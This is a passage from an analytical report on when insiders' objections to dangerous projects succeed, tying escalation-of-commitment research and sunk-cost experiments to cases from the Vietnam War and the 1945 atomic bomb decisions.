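# When Insiders Object: Timing and an Organization's Commitment to a Project

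## What counts as commitment, and why it changes the reply to an objection

People inside an organization sometimes come to believe that one of its projects is dangerous and ask their superiors to stop it. Scientists in weapons programmes have done this, as have engineers at aircraft makers and, more recently, researchers at artificial intelligence companies. Timing is one proposed explanation for why some of these requests succeed and others fail. On this account, an objection has a better chance before money, contracts, announcements and deadlines commit the organization to the project.

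George Ball, the American under secretary of state, made an argument of this kind in *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam* on 1 July 1965. American forces were then advising and assisting the South Vietnamese army against communist guerrillas, and President Lyndon Johnson had to decide whether to send large numbers of them into combat. Ball urged the government to decide at once. He wrote that combat troops would take heavy casualties, which would start "a well-nigh irreversible process" because the United States could then no longer stop short of its full objectives without humiliation. He wanted to cap deployments at the 72,000 men already authorized, tightly limit their combat role, and negotiate with North Vietnam (extract in Famous Trials, *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*). Johnson decided to go to war that same month (American Diplomacy, *Going to War in Vietnam*, 2007).

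In this report, an insider objection is a request to stop, delay or change an organization's project, made by someone who works for the organization or formally advises it. Commitment is anything that increases what the organization or its leaders would lose by stopping. The possible outcomes, from most to least successful, are that the organization stops the project, delays it, alters it or carries on unchanged. Ball's memorandum of July 1965 had the last of these outcomes. The claim examined here is that objections tend to be more successful when commitment is low.

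These definitions have two problems. A project may halt after an objection for some other reason, so the order of events doesn't settle whether the objection worked. Commitment also builds gradually, so "early" is relative. Ball wrote before the large ground war but well after the United States had begun to support South Vietnam, and he had to use part of his memorandum to argue that his colleagues exaggerated how much a compromise would damage American prestige.

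### Five kinds of commitment

Money already spent is the kind of commitment people mention most. In November 1981, when the United States Senate was reviewing the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, Senator Denton said that ending a project with $1.1 billion already in it would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, use his remark to illustrate a mistake. The $1.1 billion was gone whether or not anyone finished the waterway, so it added nothing to the future cost of stopping. But past spending does make stopping embarrassing, and Arkes and Blumer think people go on paying largely because they do not want to look wasteful.

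A contract is different because breaking it creates new costs. *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* (Bowen and Radzicki, 1991) takes an example from the memoirs of Jim Pattison, chairman of EXPO 86, the world's fair in Vancouver. In April 1984 Pattison advised the premier of British Columbia to cancel the fair unless the building unions quickly accepted a settlement. Closing that month would mean a write-off of about $80 million "plus some lawsuits", against about $950 million if the organizers struggled on to the end of 1985. A write-off mostly records money already spent, but the lawsuits would have resulted from the cancellation itself.

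Pattison also expected cancellation to be an international embarrassment and to hurt investment in the province for years. Cancelling a project does this kind of damage when it has been announced publicly, and much of the damage falls on the leaders personally, because observers punish people who change course. Kelly and Milkman, in *Escalation of Commitment*, give the example of John Kerry, whose opponents in the 2004 presidential election called him a "flip flopper" over the Iraq war. A leader may therefore refuse to halt a project even when halting it would be good for the organization.

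Deadlines mostly make delay more harmful. Once a date is set, granting an objector's request for six more months of testing means missing it, which can lead to contract penalties, a lost season, or a rival getting there first. Before then, the same request would only have added six months. A date that nobody outside the organization knows is easy to move. A deadline also leaves less time to look into the objection, which may matter as much as the money.

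Technical completion, meaning how much of the work is done, strengthens the financial case for continuing, because less remains to be paid for a finished project of the same value. Northcraft and Neale (1986) point out that in projects with large up-front costs, small finishing expenditures often bring large returns, even where those returns never recover the original outlay. People are also more willing to continue a project because it is nearly finished, a psychological tendency called the completion effect. Kelly and Milkman explain it by goal substitution theory, which holds that towards the end the wish to finish begins to displace the goals for which people started the project.

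Spending and completion usually rise together, but not always. The first formal estimate for EXPO 86 was $78 million and the final operating budget was $802 million, partly because the planners had decided on a much bigger fair. A project that grows like this can use up a great deal of money and still have most of its cost ahead of it.

Since commitment weakens objections, a project's backers have a reason to build up that commitment fast. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who openly described this strategy in 1981, which was to start construction before the anti-nuclear movement noticed. By the time protesters challenged the licence, he said, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and nobody in their right mind would stop it.

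De Bondt and Makhija (1988) report in *Throwing good money after bad?* that American utilities had abandoned 110 commercial nuclear units since 1972, close to half of the reactor capacity they had ordered. Because the share is based on orders, construction may have barely begun on some of the 110. De Bondt and Makhija attribute the cancellations to economic pressures. The costs brought several large utilities close to financial collapse, and regulators divided those costs among customers, investors and taxpayers. Heavy commitment did not prevent the utilities from stopping, but it made stopping very expensive, and who would pay became a large part of the question.

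### Sunk cost, cost to complete and exit cost

These five kinds of commitment involve three sorts of cost, which people often confuse. A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that nobody can recover. The cost to complete is what the organization must still spend to finish. An exit cost is a future loss that stopping would cause, such as a contract penalty or a lost customer.

The textbook rule is to ignore the sunk cost and weigh the other two. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that people often have good reason to respond to past spending, because it carries information, affects their reputation or leaves them short of money and time for anything else. Their argument is persuasive, but it mostly concerns how to classify these considerations. Neither reputation nor information is a reason to count the lost money itself. Damage to reputation from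 stopping is an exit cost, and what the organization has learned about the project from the spending belongs in its estimates of benefit and harm.

So the billion already spent is a bad reason for a manager to turn down a late objection, but the small sum still needed or the penalties for cancelling may be good reasons.

Suppose a project will cost 10 to build and be worth 12 when finished. It also carries a 10% chance of an accident that would cost the organization 50, an expected harm of 5, and the accident can happen only after completion. Before work starts, the project is worth 12 − 10 − 5 = −3, so someone who objects that it isn't worth doing is right. The organization goes ahead anyway, and after it has spent 6, all on useful work, someone raises the same objection with the same evidence. Finishing now costs only 4, so continuing is worth 12 − 4 − 5 = +3, while stopping is worth 0.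 The organization should now finish the project, even though it should not have started it. Over the project's whole life, it loses 3 by finishing and 6 by stopping.

Now suppose the objector brings worse news, which raises the expected harm to 9. Continuing is worth 12 − 4 − 9 = −1, so the organization should stop if it can do so without penalty. But if it has meanwhile signed a contract with a penalty of 2 for stopping, then stopping is worth −2, and it does better to continue.

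| Situation | Cost to complete | Expected harm | Exit cost | Value of continuing | Value of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | 10 | 5 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| After spending 6 | 4 | 5 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| After spending 6, with worse news | 4 | 9 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| The same, with a contract penalty | 4 | 9 | 2 | −1 | −2 |

These figures also determine how much expected harm the objector has to show. Stopping is better when the expected harm exceeds the value of the finished project, minus the cost to complete it, plus the exit cost. That threshold is 2 before the start, 8 after the organization has spent 6, and 10 once it has also signed the contract. If an accident would cost 50, the objector must persuade the organization that the risk is above 4% at the start, 16% halfway through and 20% after the signature.

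Progress and penalties raise the threshold, but past spending alone does not. If the organization had wasted the 6 and still needed 10 to finish, continuing would be worth −3, as it was before the start. Salvage value lowers the threshold. If the organization could sell the half-built project for 2, with no penalty to pay, the threshold would fall from 8 to 6.

The calculation counts only harm that the organization will bear. An objector who is worried about passengers, patients or the public may be counting much more harm, and in that case the decision cannot be defended as "rational for the organization". One also cannot assume that managers will take this wider harm into account. Armstrong's *Social Irresponsibility in Management* reports a role-playing exercise about a dangerous drug already on sale, in which none of the 57 groups given the basic version of the case would withdraw the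 drug.

### Escalation of commitment

Organizations also continue projects when an honest assessment favors stopping. Researchers call this escalation of commitment, and Kelly and Milkman reserve the term for cases where a decision-maker invests further despite objective evidence that continuing is unwise. The best-known explanation comes from the organizational psychologist Barry Staw. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), he had 240 business students role-play an investment decision and varied whether they were personally responsible for an earlier choice that had turned out badly. He proposed self-justification as the motive. People responsible for a failing decision put more into it because a recovery would prove them right and giving up would mean admitting an error. If that is correct, it matters a great deal who hears an objection. Before approval, that person has no decision to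 defend, but afterwards the objector is often asking the person who approved the project to agree that it was a mistake.

It is uncertain how much of real organizational behaviour this explains. Whyte (1993) found some support for self-justification but concluded that escalation can occur without it. Kanodia and colleagues (1989) offer a non-psychological explanation, in which managers persist because a reversal would reveal private information about their own ability, so persistence serves the manager even as it damages the firm. Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, noted that almost all the research up to then had studied individuals rather than organizations. Hindsight is also a problem, because people remember the warnings that came true. Staw (1981) quoted Ball's memorandum as an example of the pattern and then asked whether such stories show a real tendency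 to err or are only reconstructed after the event.

### Evidence of danger grows with time

The points so far favour objecting early, but early objectors usually know less. Before a project starts, its dangers are forecasts, and a decision-maker can answer one forecast with another. Tests, accidents and failures come later, and they can raise the estimate of harm faster than commitment raises the threshold. An objector with weak evidence could ask for a delay instead of a halt. That request has an economic basis, because a firm that invests under uncertainty gives up the option to wait for new information. Pindyck, in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, counts the value of that option as part of the investment's cost.

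Ball's own story shows both effects. In *Interview II*, in 1971, Ball described his memoranda to Johnson as "a rearguard action". With each new decision he accepted what the government had already done, because trying to reopen it would have been futile and he would have lost his credibility. In November 1967 he repeated his dissent to a group of senior outside advisers and thought that nobody in the room supported him. The group met again in March 1968, soon after the Tet offensive, a wave of communist attacks across South Vietnam. This time the official briefings were very pessimistic, and most of the advisers had changed their minds. McGeorge Bundy, who had been Johnson's national security adviser when Ball wrote in 1965, told the president that he now agreed with Ball. Ball believed that Johnson was shaken and decided to settle for less than his original aims. On the scale used here,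 that counts as an altered project, since the war itself passed to the next president. The course of the war persuaded the advisers in 1968, and nobody could have shown them that in July 1965.

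## What experiments show about stopping projects and hearing warnings

The claim that early objections work better depends on managers becoming less willing to stop a project, or less attentive to people who warn them about it, as commitment builds. Psychologists and economists have tested willingness to stop many times, usually by asking students what they would do in an imagined business, but they have studied warnings less. The most direct test would be to have the same person raise the same danger early in some projects and late in others, and then compare which projects were stopped. None of the studies below did quite that, so most provide only indirect evidence about timing.

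### Money spent and work completed

In 1990 Howard Garland, a management researcher, asked 407 students to imagine running a project to build an aircraft that radar could not detect. Each student read that the company had already paid for a share of the project, which varied from 10% to 90% between students. Their willingness to continue rose in a straight line with the share already paid. Their estimates of the project's profit did not change significantly, so better financial prospects do not seem to explain the rise.

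Garland's design could not show that the money was responsible, because in his scenario a project that was 90% paid for was also 90% finished. A project that has used more money is not always closer to completion. A company might have spent $12 million on a five-year project that is half done, and $200,000 on a small one that needs one more month. Conlon and Garland (1993) used this example in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, then ran two experiments that varied spending and completion separately.

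In the first experiment, 582 business students read about a company with a $10 million budget for a sonar-scrambling material for submarines. Some read that the company had spent $1 million, $5 million or $9 million of the budget, and others read nothing about spending. Some also read that the engineers considered the project 10%, 50% or 90% complete, and again others got no figure. Every combination occurred. Each student then gave the probability, from 0 to 100%, that they would authorize the next $1 million. These were the average answers from students who had both pieces of information:

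| Already spent | 10% complete | 50% complete | 90% complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 57 | 60 | 66 |
| $5 million | 58 | 71 | 76 |
| $9 million | 61 | 60 | 75 |

Willingness was highest at 90% complete in every row. Spending made no consistent difference, and its overall effect was not statistically significant.

The students also said how likely they were to authorize all the money left in the budget, and here past spending did seem to matter. The average rose from 37% among those who had spent $1 million to 60% among those who had spent $9 million. But students who had spent $9 million had only $1 million left to authorize, a much smaller commitment. Conlon and Garland removed this difference in a second experiment, with 226 students. Whenever a scenario mentioned a budget, $9 million of it remained, whether the company had spent $1 million or $9 million. The apparent effect of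 past spending disappeared, but completion still mattered. Students whose project was 90% complete put the chance of authorizing the next $1 million at 58%, against 40% for those whose project was 10% complete.

If this holds outside the classroom, a project that has already cost a lot but is far from finished may be easier to stop than a cheap one that is nearly done.

The students' preference for nearly finished projects could be rational, because such projects usually cost less to finish. But the students don't appear to have worked out the remaining cost carefully. At the same rate of spending, a project that has used $9 million to complete 10% of the work will need another $81 million, whereas one that has used $1 million to get equally far will need $9 million. Anyone who did this sum should have been much less willing to continue the more expensive project, but in the second experiment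 the answers for the two projects were almost identical, at 39% and 40%. Some students may have assumed that the $9 million left in the budget would be enough, but many seem to have reacted to the percentage completed rather than the remaining cost.

Some of the combinations were also rather strange, as Conlon and Garland acknowledged. A company that had used 90% of its budget to complete 10% of a project would probably have investigated or stopped it long before then. And the participants were students reading a short scenario in class, whose decisions had no consequences for them.

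Garland and Conlon (1998), in *Too Close to Quit*, answered part of this criticism by repeating the work with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced business students. They again found strong support for the completion effect and no sign of the usual sunk cost effect. They also pointed to TAURUS, a share settlement system for the London Stock Exchange, whose sponsors abandoned it partly because it was still far from complete. A smaller example is EXPO 86, the Vancouver fair whose budget had grown so much. The opening deadline made the fair hard to cancel, and the organizers pressed on with it, but they dropped some buildings that had not been started because these could not be ready in time.

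### Decisions with real money

Most experiments on escalation of commitment have used hypothetical scenarios, as *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* points out, but people may not know what they would really do. Real stakes can even reverse the result. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022) had participants make an initial investment and then decide whether to put in more. The larger the first investment, the less likely they were to continue. In hypothetical scenarios, the same researchers found the standard bias towards continuing.

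They think the reversal could come from risk aversion, if people consider each decision on its own, or from loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Loss aversion is a slightly awkward explanation because psychologists have long used people's attitude to losses to explain why they persist. According to prospect theory, which describes how people choose between risky options, people will often gamble to avoid a certain loss. Abandoning a project makes the loss certain, while continuing offers some hope of avoiding it.

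In *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, Wang and Keil combined 20 experiments and found a large sunk cost effect, which was stronger for information technology projects. That is a lot of evidence to weigh against a single reversal. But combining experiments cannot correct a flaw they share, and researchers in this field have often used imaginary money or let spending and completion rise together. Economists are still arguing about the effect. In 2025, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski published *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost: Experiments Revisiting the Elusive Effect*.

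Evidence from outside the laboratory has its own problem. People who pay more for something often wanted it more to begin with, so the price may not be why they hold on to it for longer. For example, Staw and Hoang found in 1995 that American basketball teams persisted with players they had picked early in the annual draft. The teams may have been reluctant to waste a valuable pick, but they may also have thought highly of these players and been slow to learn otherwise.

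Arkes and Blumer avoided this problem by giving theatre subscribers discounts at random. Those who got a smaller discount, and so paid more, went to more performances. But going to a play one has already paid for is very different from continuing a large project that is in trouble.

*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) compares companies that, by luck, paid more or less for a business they acquired, and examines which of them later sold it. In some mergers the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares, so the price can change before the deal closes. Suppose a buyer signs a binding agreement to hand over one million shares when each is worth $100, which makes the price $100 million. If a rise in the stock market takes the shares to $108 before the deal closes, the buyer pays $108 million for the same business. If the market falls and takes the shares down with it, the buyer pays less.

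Buyers kept their acquisitions longer when market movements had happened to raise the cost of the deal. Deals at the 75th percentile of this cost increase were later sold at a rate 8% to 9% lower than deals at the 25th percentile, so about 91 or 92 companies sold for every 100 that would otherwise have done so. The working-paper version of *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2020) compares this to the effect of moving from the 50th to the 65th percentile in annual stock performance after the merger. The effect is noticeable, but far too small to make companies keep every bad purchase.

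The working paper covered 558 acquisitions, with a median cost of $99 million. A rising market might discourage companies from selling for some reason unrelated to the price they paid. Guenzel tested this in two situations where market movements could not affect the price: after the deals had closed, and in mergers whose contracts fixed the price in dollars. He did not find that market movements predicted later sales in either case, which makes the sunk cost explanation much more convincing.

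He also wrote down a simple model of the manager's decision. Let *P* be what another company would pay for the business, *W* what it is worth to its present owner, and *C* what the owner originally paid. The number κ (kappa) measures how much the original cost weighs on the manager. The manager sells only if

*P* − *W* > κ*C*.

A manager who ignores sunk costs has a κ of zero and sells whenever the business is worth more to someone else. Suppose instead that a manager has a κ of 0.2 and that the business is worth 80 to the company and 100 to a buyer, so selling would bring a gain of 20. If the business cost 90, the manager needs a gain of more than 18 and sells. If a rise in the market before closing had raised the cost to 110, the manager would need a gain of more than 22 and would keep the business, even though the business itself is the same.

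The same reasoning applies to objections. Past spending raises the amount of harm an objector has to show a manager like this one, because the objector must also overcome the extra κ*C*. It has no such effect with a manager who ignores sunk costs.

Keeping these businesses also seems to have been costly. Guenzel estimated when each company would have sold if the purchase price had not risen. Between that date and the actual announcement of a sale, the average company's shares returned 3.8% less than expected. The loss fell mostly on companies for which the unwanted business was a substantial part of the whole, which suggests that the business caused the loss.

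### The person who made the original decision

The effect was concentrated in years when the chief executive who had made the acquisition was still in office. In the working paper, it was 30% to 50% weaker after that person left. This fits the idea that people persist to justify their own earlier choices. Guenzel argues against the explanation of Kanodia and colleagues that managers persist to hide their lack of ability. The price changes he studied came from the stock market, and he found them unrelated to the quality of the managers or the businesses they bought.

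Weisbach found in 1995 that companies were more likely to sell an acquisition after replacing the chief executive who led it. But a board may hire a new chief executive because it wants a different strategy, or the new chief executive may have different beliefs. Guenzel's finding is more informative because it shows that the link between an accidental cost and the later decision weakened when the chief executive who made the acquisition left.

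The laboratory evidence about responsibility is less clear. In their second experiment, Conlon and Garland told some students that they had made the original investment themselves, and others that they were newly hired consultants and the company president had made it. This had no effect on the answers. Conlon and Garland thought that a short written scenario probably did not make anyone feel very responsible, which seems right, since the students had no career or reputation attached to the project.

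Staw's original experiment on responsibility also failed to replicate when Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers repeated it with Polish-speaking participants in 2021, as *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* notes. Hardly any experiments have made participants responsible for a decision with real consequences. Researchers have also done little to compare self-justification with rival explanations. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, noted that over 35 years of research had produced many explanations of escalation but little systematic investigation of them.

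Evidence from real executives spending large sums deserves more weight here than scenarios in which participants probably didn't feel responsible. It suggests that a change of leadership can reopen a decision that had seemed settled, giving a late objection a second chance. Conlon and Garland also thought companies might do well to have someone other than the original decision-maker decide on later funding. This would probably help only in part, since the attachment to costly acquisitions weakened but did not disappear after the chief executive left.

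### Bad news at different stages

People may be keener to continue a nearly finished project and still take bad news about it seriously. In Conlon and Garland's first experiment, half the students read that a competitor's product was cheaper and easier to use than their own, and the other half read the opposite. The average chance of authorizing the next $1 million was 54% among students who got the bad news and 77% among those who got the good news. This 23-point gap is nearly twice as large as the difference between projects that were 10% and 90% complete. Conlon and Garland found no sign that the effect of the news depended on how complete the project was.

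This part of their work is the most relevant to objections, although they weren't studying them. If bad news lowers willingness to continue by about the same amount at every stage, late objections can fail more often without managers becoming less responsive to them. Managers start out more willing to continue late in a project, so the same news is less likely to stop them. In the second experiment, every student read that the competitor had a superior product. Their willingness to authorize more money averaged 40%, below even odds, when the project was 10% complete, and 58% when it was 90% complete.

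The first experiment had only 15 to 20 students for each combination of spending, completion and news, so it could have missed a moderate difference between stages. The news was also commercial, and the scenario presented it as fact, whereas an engineer who says that a product may kill people usually has to persuade managers that this is true.

The first experiment gave a hint that completion affects how people interpret bad news. Students rated the threat from the competitor at 67 out of 100 when their project was 10% complete and 58 when it was 90% complete, perhaps because enthusiasm about their own progress made them less critical. But in the second experiment the ratings were 74 and 71, which was not a significant difference. Harvey and Victoravich (2009), in *The Influence of Forward-Looking Antecedents, Uncertainty, and Anticipatory Emotions on Project Escalation*, found that the level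 of progress affected how uncertain people were about a failing project. People who were less uncertain, or felt more positive about its future, tended to commit more to it.

In two experiments, He and Mittal (2007), in *The Effect Of Decision Risk And Project Stage On Escalation Of Commitment*, found that the riskiness of the decision influenced escalation most when the project was about half complete. Their explanation is that people invest early on partly to learn more about the project, and near the end to finish it. Halfway through, neither motive is strong, so people are less inclined to commit more money and risk has more influence on their decisions.

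If that is right, the best time to raise a danger may be the middle of a project, when the first test results may also be available. This is a problem for any simple rule that earlier is better. It is less of a problem for the claim that people should object before a project starts, because even the early stage in these experiments came after the project had begun. Someone who needs to spend money to learn about a project they have begun is in a different position from someone who has yet to approve it. The riskiness of a decision is also not the same as a colleague's warning about it. And in Conlon and Garland's averages, willingness to continue did not dip in the middle. It was 60% when the project was 10% complete, 64% at 50% and 72% at 90%.

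### Why managers ignore warnings

Keil and Robey coined the term "deaf effect" in 1999 for cases in which people in authority ignore signs of trouble in a project. They had interviewed auditors who tried to blow the whistle on failing computer projects. Some said managers had ignored them, and some had lost their jobs.

Cuellar (2009), in *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, studied the deaf effect with three laboratory experiments and a case study. Decision-makers tended to dismiss bad news as irrelevant when they did not find the person reporting it credible and when they thought the project was unlikely to fail. They were also more likely to ignore it if they had an illusion of control over events or thought the setting was highly political.

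Cuellar's results do not simply favour early warnings. At the start of a project there may be little sign of trouble, so a manager can easily judge the risk to be low and disregard warnings. Later, the risk may be more obvious. The objector's credibility may also change, since a correct prediction about an early test makes their next prediction harder to dismiss.

In a later experiment, the warning came when the project was close to launch. In *Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms to Overcome the Deaf Effect*, 171 students at two Belgian universities imagined that they were senior managers at an insurance company, in charge of a computer system that would let people see all their pension information. The company expected to gain €60 million if it was first to offer a reliable service, but nothing if the system was late or proved unreliable in its first month. The project was under time pressure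 when an internal auditor reported serious weaknesses in the testing and advised the manager to change course.

The researchers varied the auditor's reputation and the wording of his warning. Some students read that the auditor had long worked with project teams and that management trusted him as a partner. Others read that he had a history of exposing and embarrassing project owners and that management saw him as an opponent. Some warnings also said that most of the manager's colleagues changed course in these circumstances.

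Students were much less inclined to continue as planned when the auditor was a trusted partner of management than when he was an opponent, with a standardized effect of −0.44. The line about colleagues had an effect of only −0.15, and when the researchers looked at the two kinds of auditor separately, it strengthened the partner's warning but not the opponent's. The result for this line is not very secure, because the researchers excluded 44 students who could not correctly recall whether their warning had included it, and the effect was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction. The finding about trust is much stronger statistically and agrees with an earlier study by Nuijten and colleagues, which tested both students and practitioners.

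These students had inherited the project, so they had no past decision of their own to defend, but they would lose a large prize if they missed the deadline. Their situation is a fairly good model of a late objection to a new manager, and it shows that the choice of messenger can still matter a great deal at that point. It also gives an objector a reason to build a good working relationship before having anything to object to. But an auditor's job is to report problems, and an engineer or researcher who reports them without being asked may get a different response. Cuellar did find that people's formal roles affected the deaf effect.

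The project in the experiment was always close to launch, so the results can't show whether managers would have listened better a year earlier. The researchers suggested studying timing in future work, but they meant the manager's schedule more than the project's. For example, a manager might be more willing to act on a warning just after a performance appraisal than just before one.

### The timing of a suggestion

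Of these studies, only *Effects of message, source, and context on evaluations of employee voice behavior* (Whiting and colleagues, 2012) varied when a person spoke up. Conlon and Garland varied the stage of the project, as did He and Mittal, but no particular person was objecting to it. Guenzel looked at how past costs affect later decisions, as did Negrini and colleagues. This bears on timing only if those costs build up before the objection.

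Whiting and colleagues ran three laboratory studies in which people judged the performance of an employee who had recommended a change. They varied the employee's expertise and trustworthiness, whether the employee offered a solution, and whether the message was positive or negative. They also varied two features of the context: the timing of the suggestion and whether the organization's norms favoured speaking up or keeping quiet. At least one feature each of the speaker, the message, and the context affected the ratings. Most of these effects were indirect and depended on whether the raters liked the employee, thought the employee wanted to help others, and saw the suggestion as constructive.

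This helps explain why some people hesitate to speak, since a poor rating can damage a career. It is weaker evidence about whether their objections succeed, because the studies measured opinions of the speaker, not whether anyone adopted the suggestion. A manager may carry on with a project despite thinking well of the engineer who raised a problem in good time, or call off a launch over a serious problem despite resenting the engineer who raised it only a week before.

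## The atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb, 1944 to 1950

The experiments did not compare early and late objections by the same people, but the history of American nuclear scientists in the 1940s comes close to such a comparison. In the summer of 1945, when the first atomic bombs were only weeks from completion, a group of these scientists asked the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. In October 1949 a committee of government advisers, some of whom had taken part in the arguments of 1945, recommended against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, for which nobody yet had a workable design. The government rejected both appeals, although the one in 1949 should have had the better chance if early objections are more likely to succeed.

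### Building the atomic bomb

President Franklin Roosevelt made the largest commitments in 1942. In the middle of the year he brought in the Army Corps of Engineers to run full-scale production, under the name Manhattan Project. Several countries had research programmes during the war, but only the United States went on to production. According to Nuclear Secrecy, the blog of the historian Alex Wellerstein, this step gave the country a bomb by 1945. On 28 December Roosevelt approved full-scale plants to make enriched uranium and plutonium, the two possible explosives. The report he approved itemized $0.5 billion of spending. The eventual cost was more than $2 billion, according to a history published by OSTI, the scientific information office of the US Department of Energy.

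General Leslie Groves, the project's director, reported in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the planners had started three major plants at once because they expected at least one of the methods to fail. None failed, but none worked well enough for the planners to safely drop the others. By April 1945 about 79,000 people were building or operating the uranium plants in Tennessee, and the plutonium plant in Washington state was essentially complete.

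Objectors would have faced the least resistance in 1942, but few scientists on the project wanted to object then because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Their main reason for objecting appeared only after that fear had gone, and by then the plants were running.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had come with the British contingent to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Late that year it became clear that the Germans had given up their own bomb project. Rotblat recalled in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985) that this removed his whole reason for being there. He asked permission to return to Britain and sailed on Christmas Eve.

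The project was by then very expensive. James Byrnes, who directed war mobilization, warned Roosevelt in a memorandum of 3 March 1945 that spending was approaching $2 billion with no assurance yet of a bomb. But the expense was not an obstacle for Rotblat, because he asked only to leave the project, never to stop it, and his superiors would lose just one physicist by agreeing. James Chadwick, who led the British contingent, even saw advantages in having him back in Liverpool, as his biographer Brown notes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025).

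Rotblat's departure was therefore not really an insider objection, and the security officers made sure it could not become one. They first produced a dossier accusing him of spying. Their chief conceded that it was worthless but forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so colleagues with similar doubts had no way of learning that someone had acted on them.

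Rotblat asked people, before and long afterwards, why they had stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some accepted that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to campaign against it in peacetime. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but were afraid for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide.

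The first answer resembles the completion effect, but it comes from one man's recollection forty years later. Brown calls the circumstances of Rotblat's departure "far more complicated" than Rotblat's published account, and *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that Rotblat's own papers are inconsistent with parts of that account.

### The Interim Committee and the Franck Report

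Roosevelt died in April 1945. On 25 April, Groves and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, gave President Harry Truman his first full briefing on the bomb. Groves expected to test a plutonium bomb in early July and to have a uranium bomb ready by about 1 August, without needing to test it. The air force had already trained a special bomber group, whose first members were about to leave for their overseas base. Groves wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

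On 31 May Stimson's Interim Committee, a group of senior officials and scientific administrators, agreed that the best target for the bomb would be a war plant surrounded by workers' houses. It soon recommended an attack as early as possible and without warning. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, gives some of the committee's reasons: after a warning, the bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or move American prisoners into the area, and the shock of a new weapon would be lost. Stimson took the recommendation to Truman on 6 June.

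The best-known objection came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and began as a response to this recommendation. The laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, briefed his staff on the Interim Committee's findings on 2 June, which set off "a flurry of activity", according to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. By 11 June seven scientists under the physicist James Franck had written a report. The laboratory's main job had been to prove that a chain reaction and plutonium production were possible, and Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) suggests that its scientists had more opportunity for second thoughts once the main work had moved to other sites.

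Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, wanted the government to reveal the weapon by demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. They did not ask it to stop making bombs, and they accepted that the United States might still use one if Japan refused an ultimatum after the demonstration and the United Nations and the American public approved. They thought a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement, and that without an agreement a nuclear arms race would start at once.

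They also had an argument for readers who thought such an agreement hopeless. If an arms race was inevitable, the United States should want it to begin as late as possible, because the country was about to learn how to make bomb material from more abundant elements and could use the time to extend its lead. In that case, the government should hold back even the demonstration. This argument for delay did not depend on sympathy for Japanese civilians, and it suited a military audience well.

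Franck and his colleagues expected the objection that taxpayers had paid too much for the bomb to leave it unused. They replied that the country had large stocks of poison gas and did not use them, and that recent polls showed public opposition to using gas even if it would speed up victory. They argued that the public could therefore understand that some weapons were only for extreme emergencies. They added that the plants and materials could be used for peaceful purposes such as power production, which amounted to claiming that the project had salvage value in the earlier calculation.

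Franck took the report to Washington to give to Stimson. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, so he left it with an assistant. Compton attached a note that urged Stimson to study the report but criticized it for ignoring the lives that using the bomb would probably save. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted much of the report, later remembered feeling that the scientists were inside a "soundproof wall".

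The Interim Committee's scientific panel, made up of Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, did consider one part of the request, the idea of a demonstration. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), dated 16 June, they wrote that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They admitted that scientific colleagues disagreed, and that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems. The Interim Committee sided with the panel on 21 June.

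Stimson may not have seen the Franck Report itself, but his special assistant, George Harrison, summarized its basic arguments for him in a memorandum of 26 June, which is reproduced in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005). The committee had confirmed its advice five days earlier. The objection therefore reached a man who could have reopened the question with the president, but only in summary and after he had a settled recommendation to defend.

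Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee, was a more senior dissenter but had no more success. On 27 June he proposed that the United States give Japan a preliminary warning. Historians disagree about whether he raised this with Truman. Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that he did, and that Truman replied that he had already examined the matter. Barton Bernstein points out that Bard later denied such a meeting, and that the White House appointment logs support his denial.

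### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, a physicist on Franck's committee, made a last attempt in July. His first petition, dated July 3, asked the president not to use atomic bombs at all in the present phase of the war. He collected 59 signatures for it in Chicago (Szilard, 1945, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*), but instead of submitting it, he rewrote it to attract wider support.

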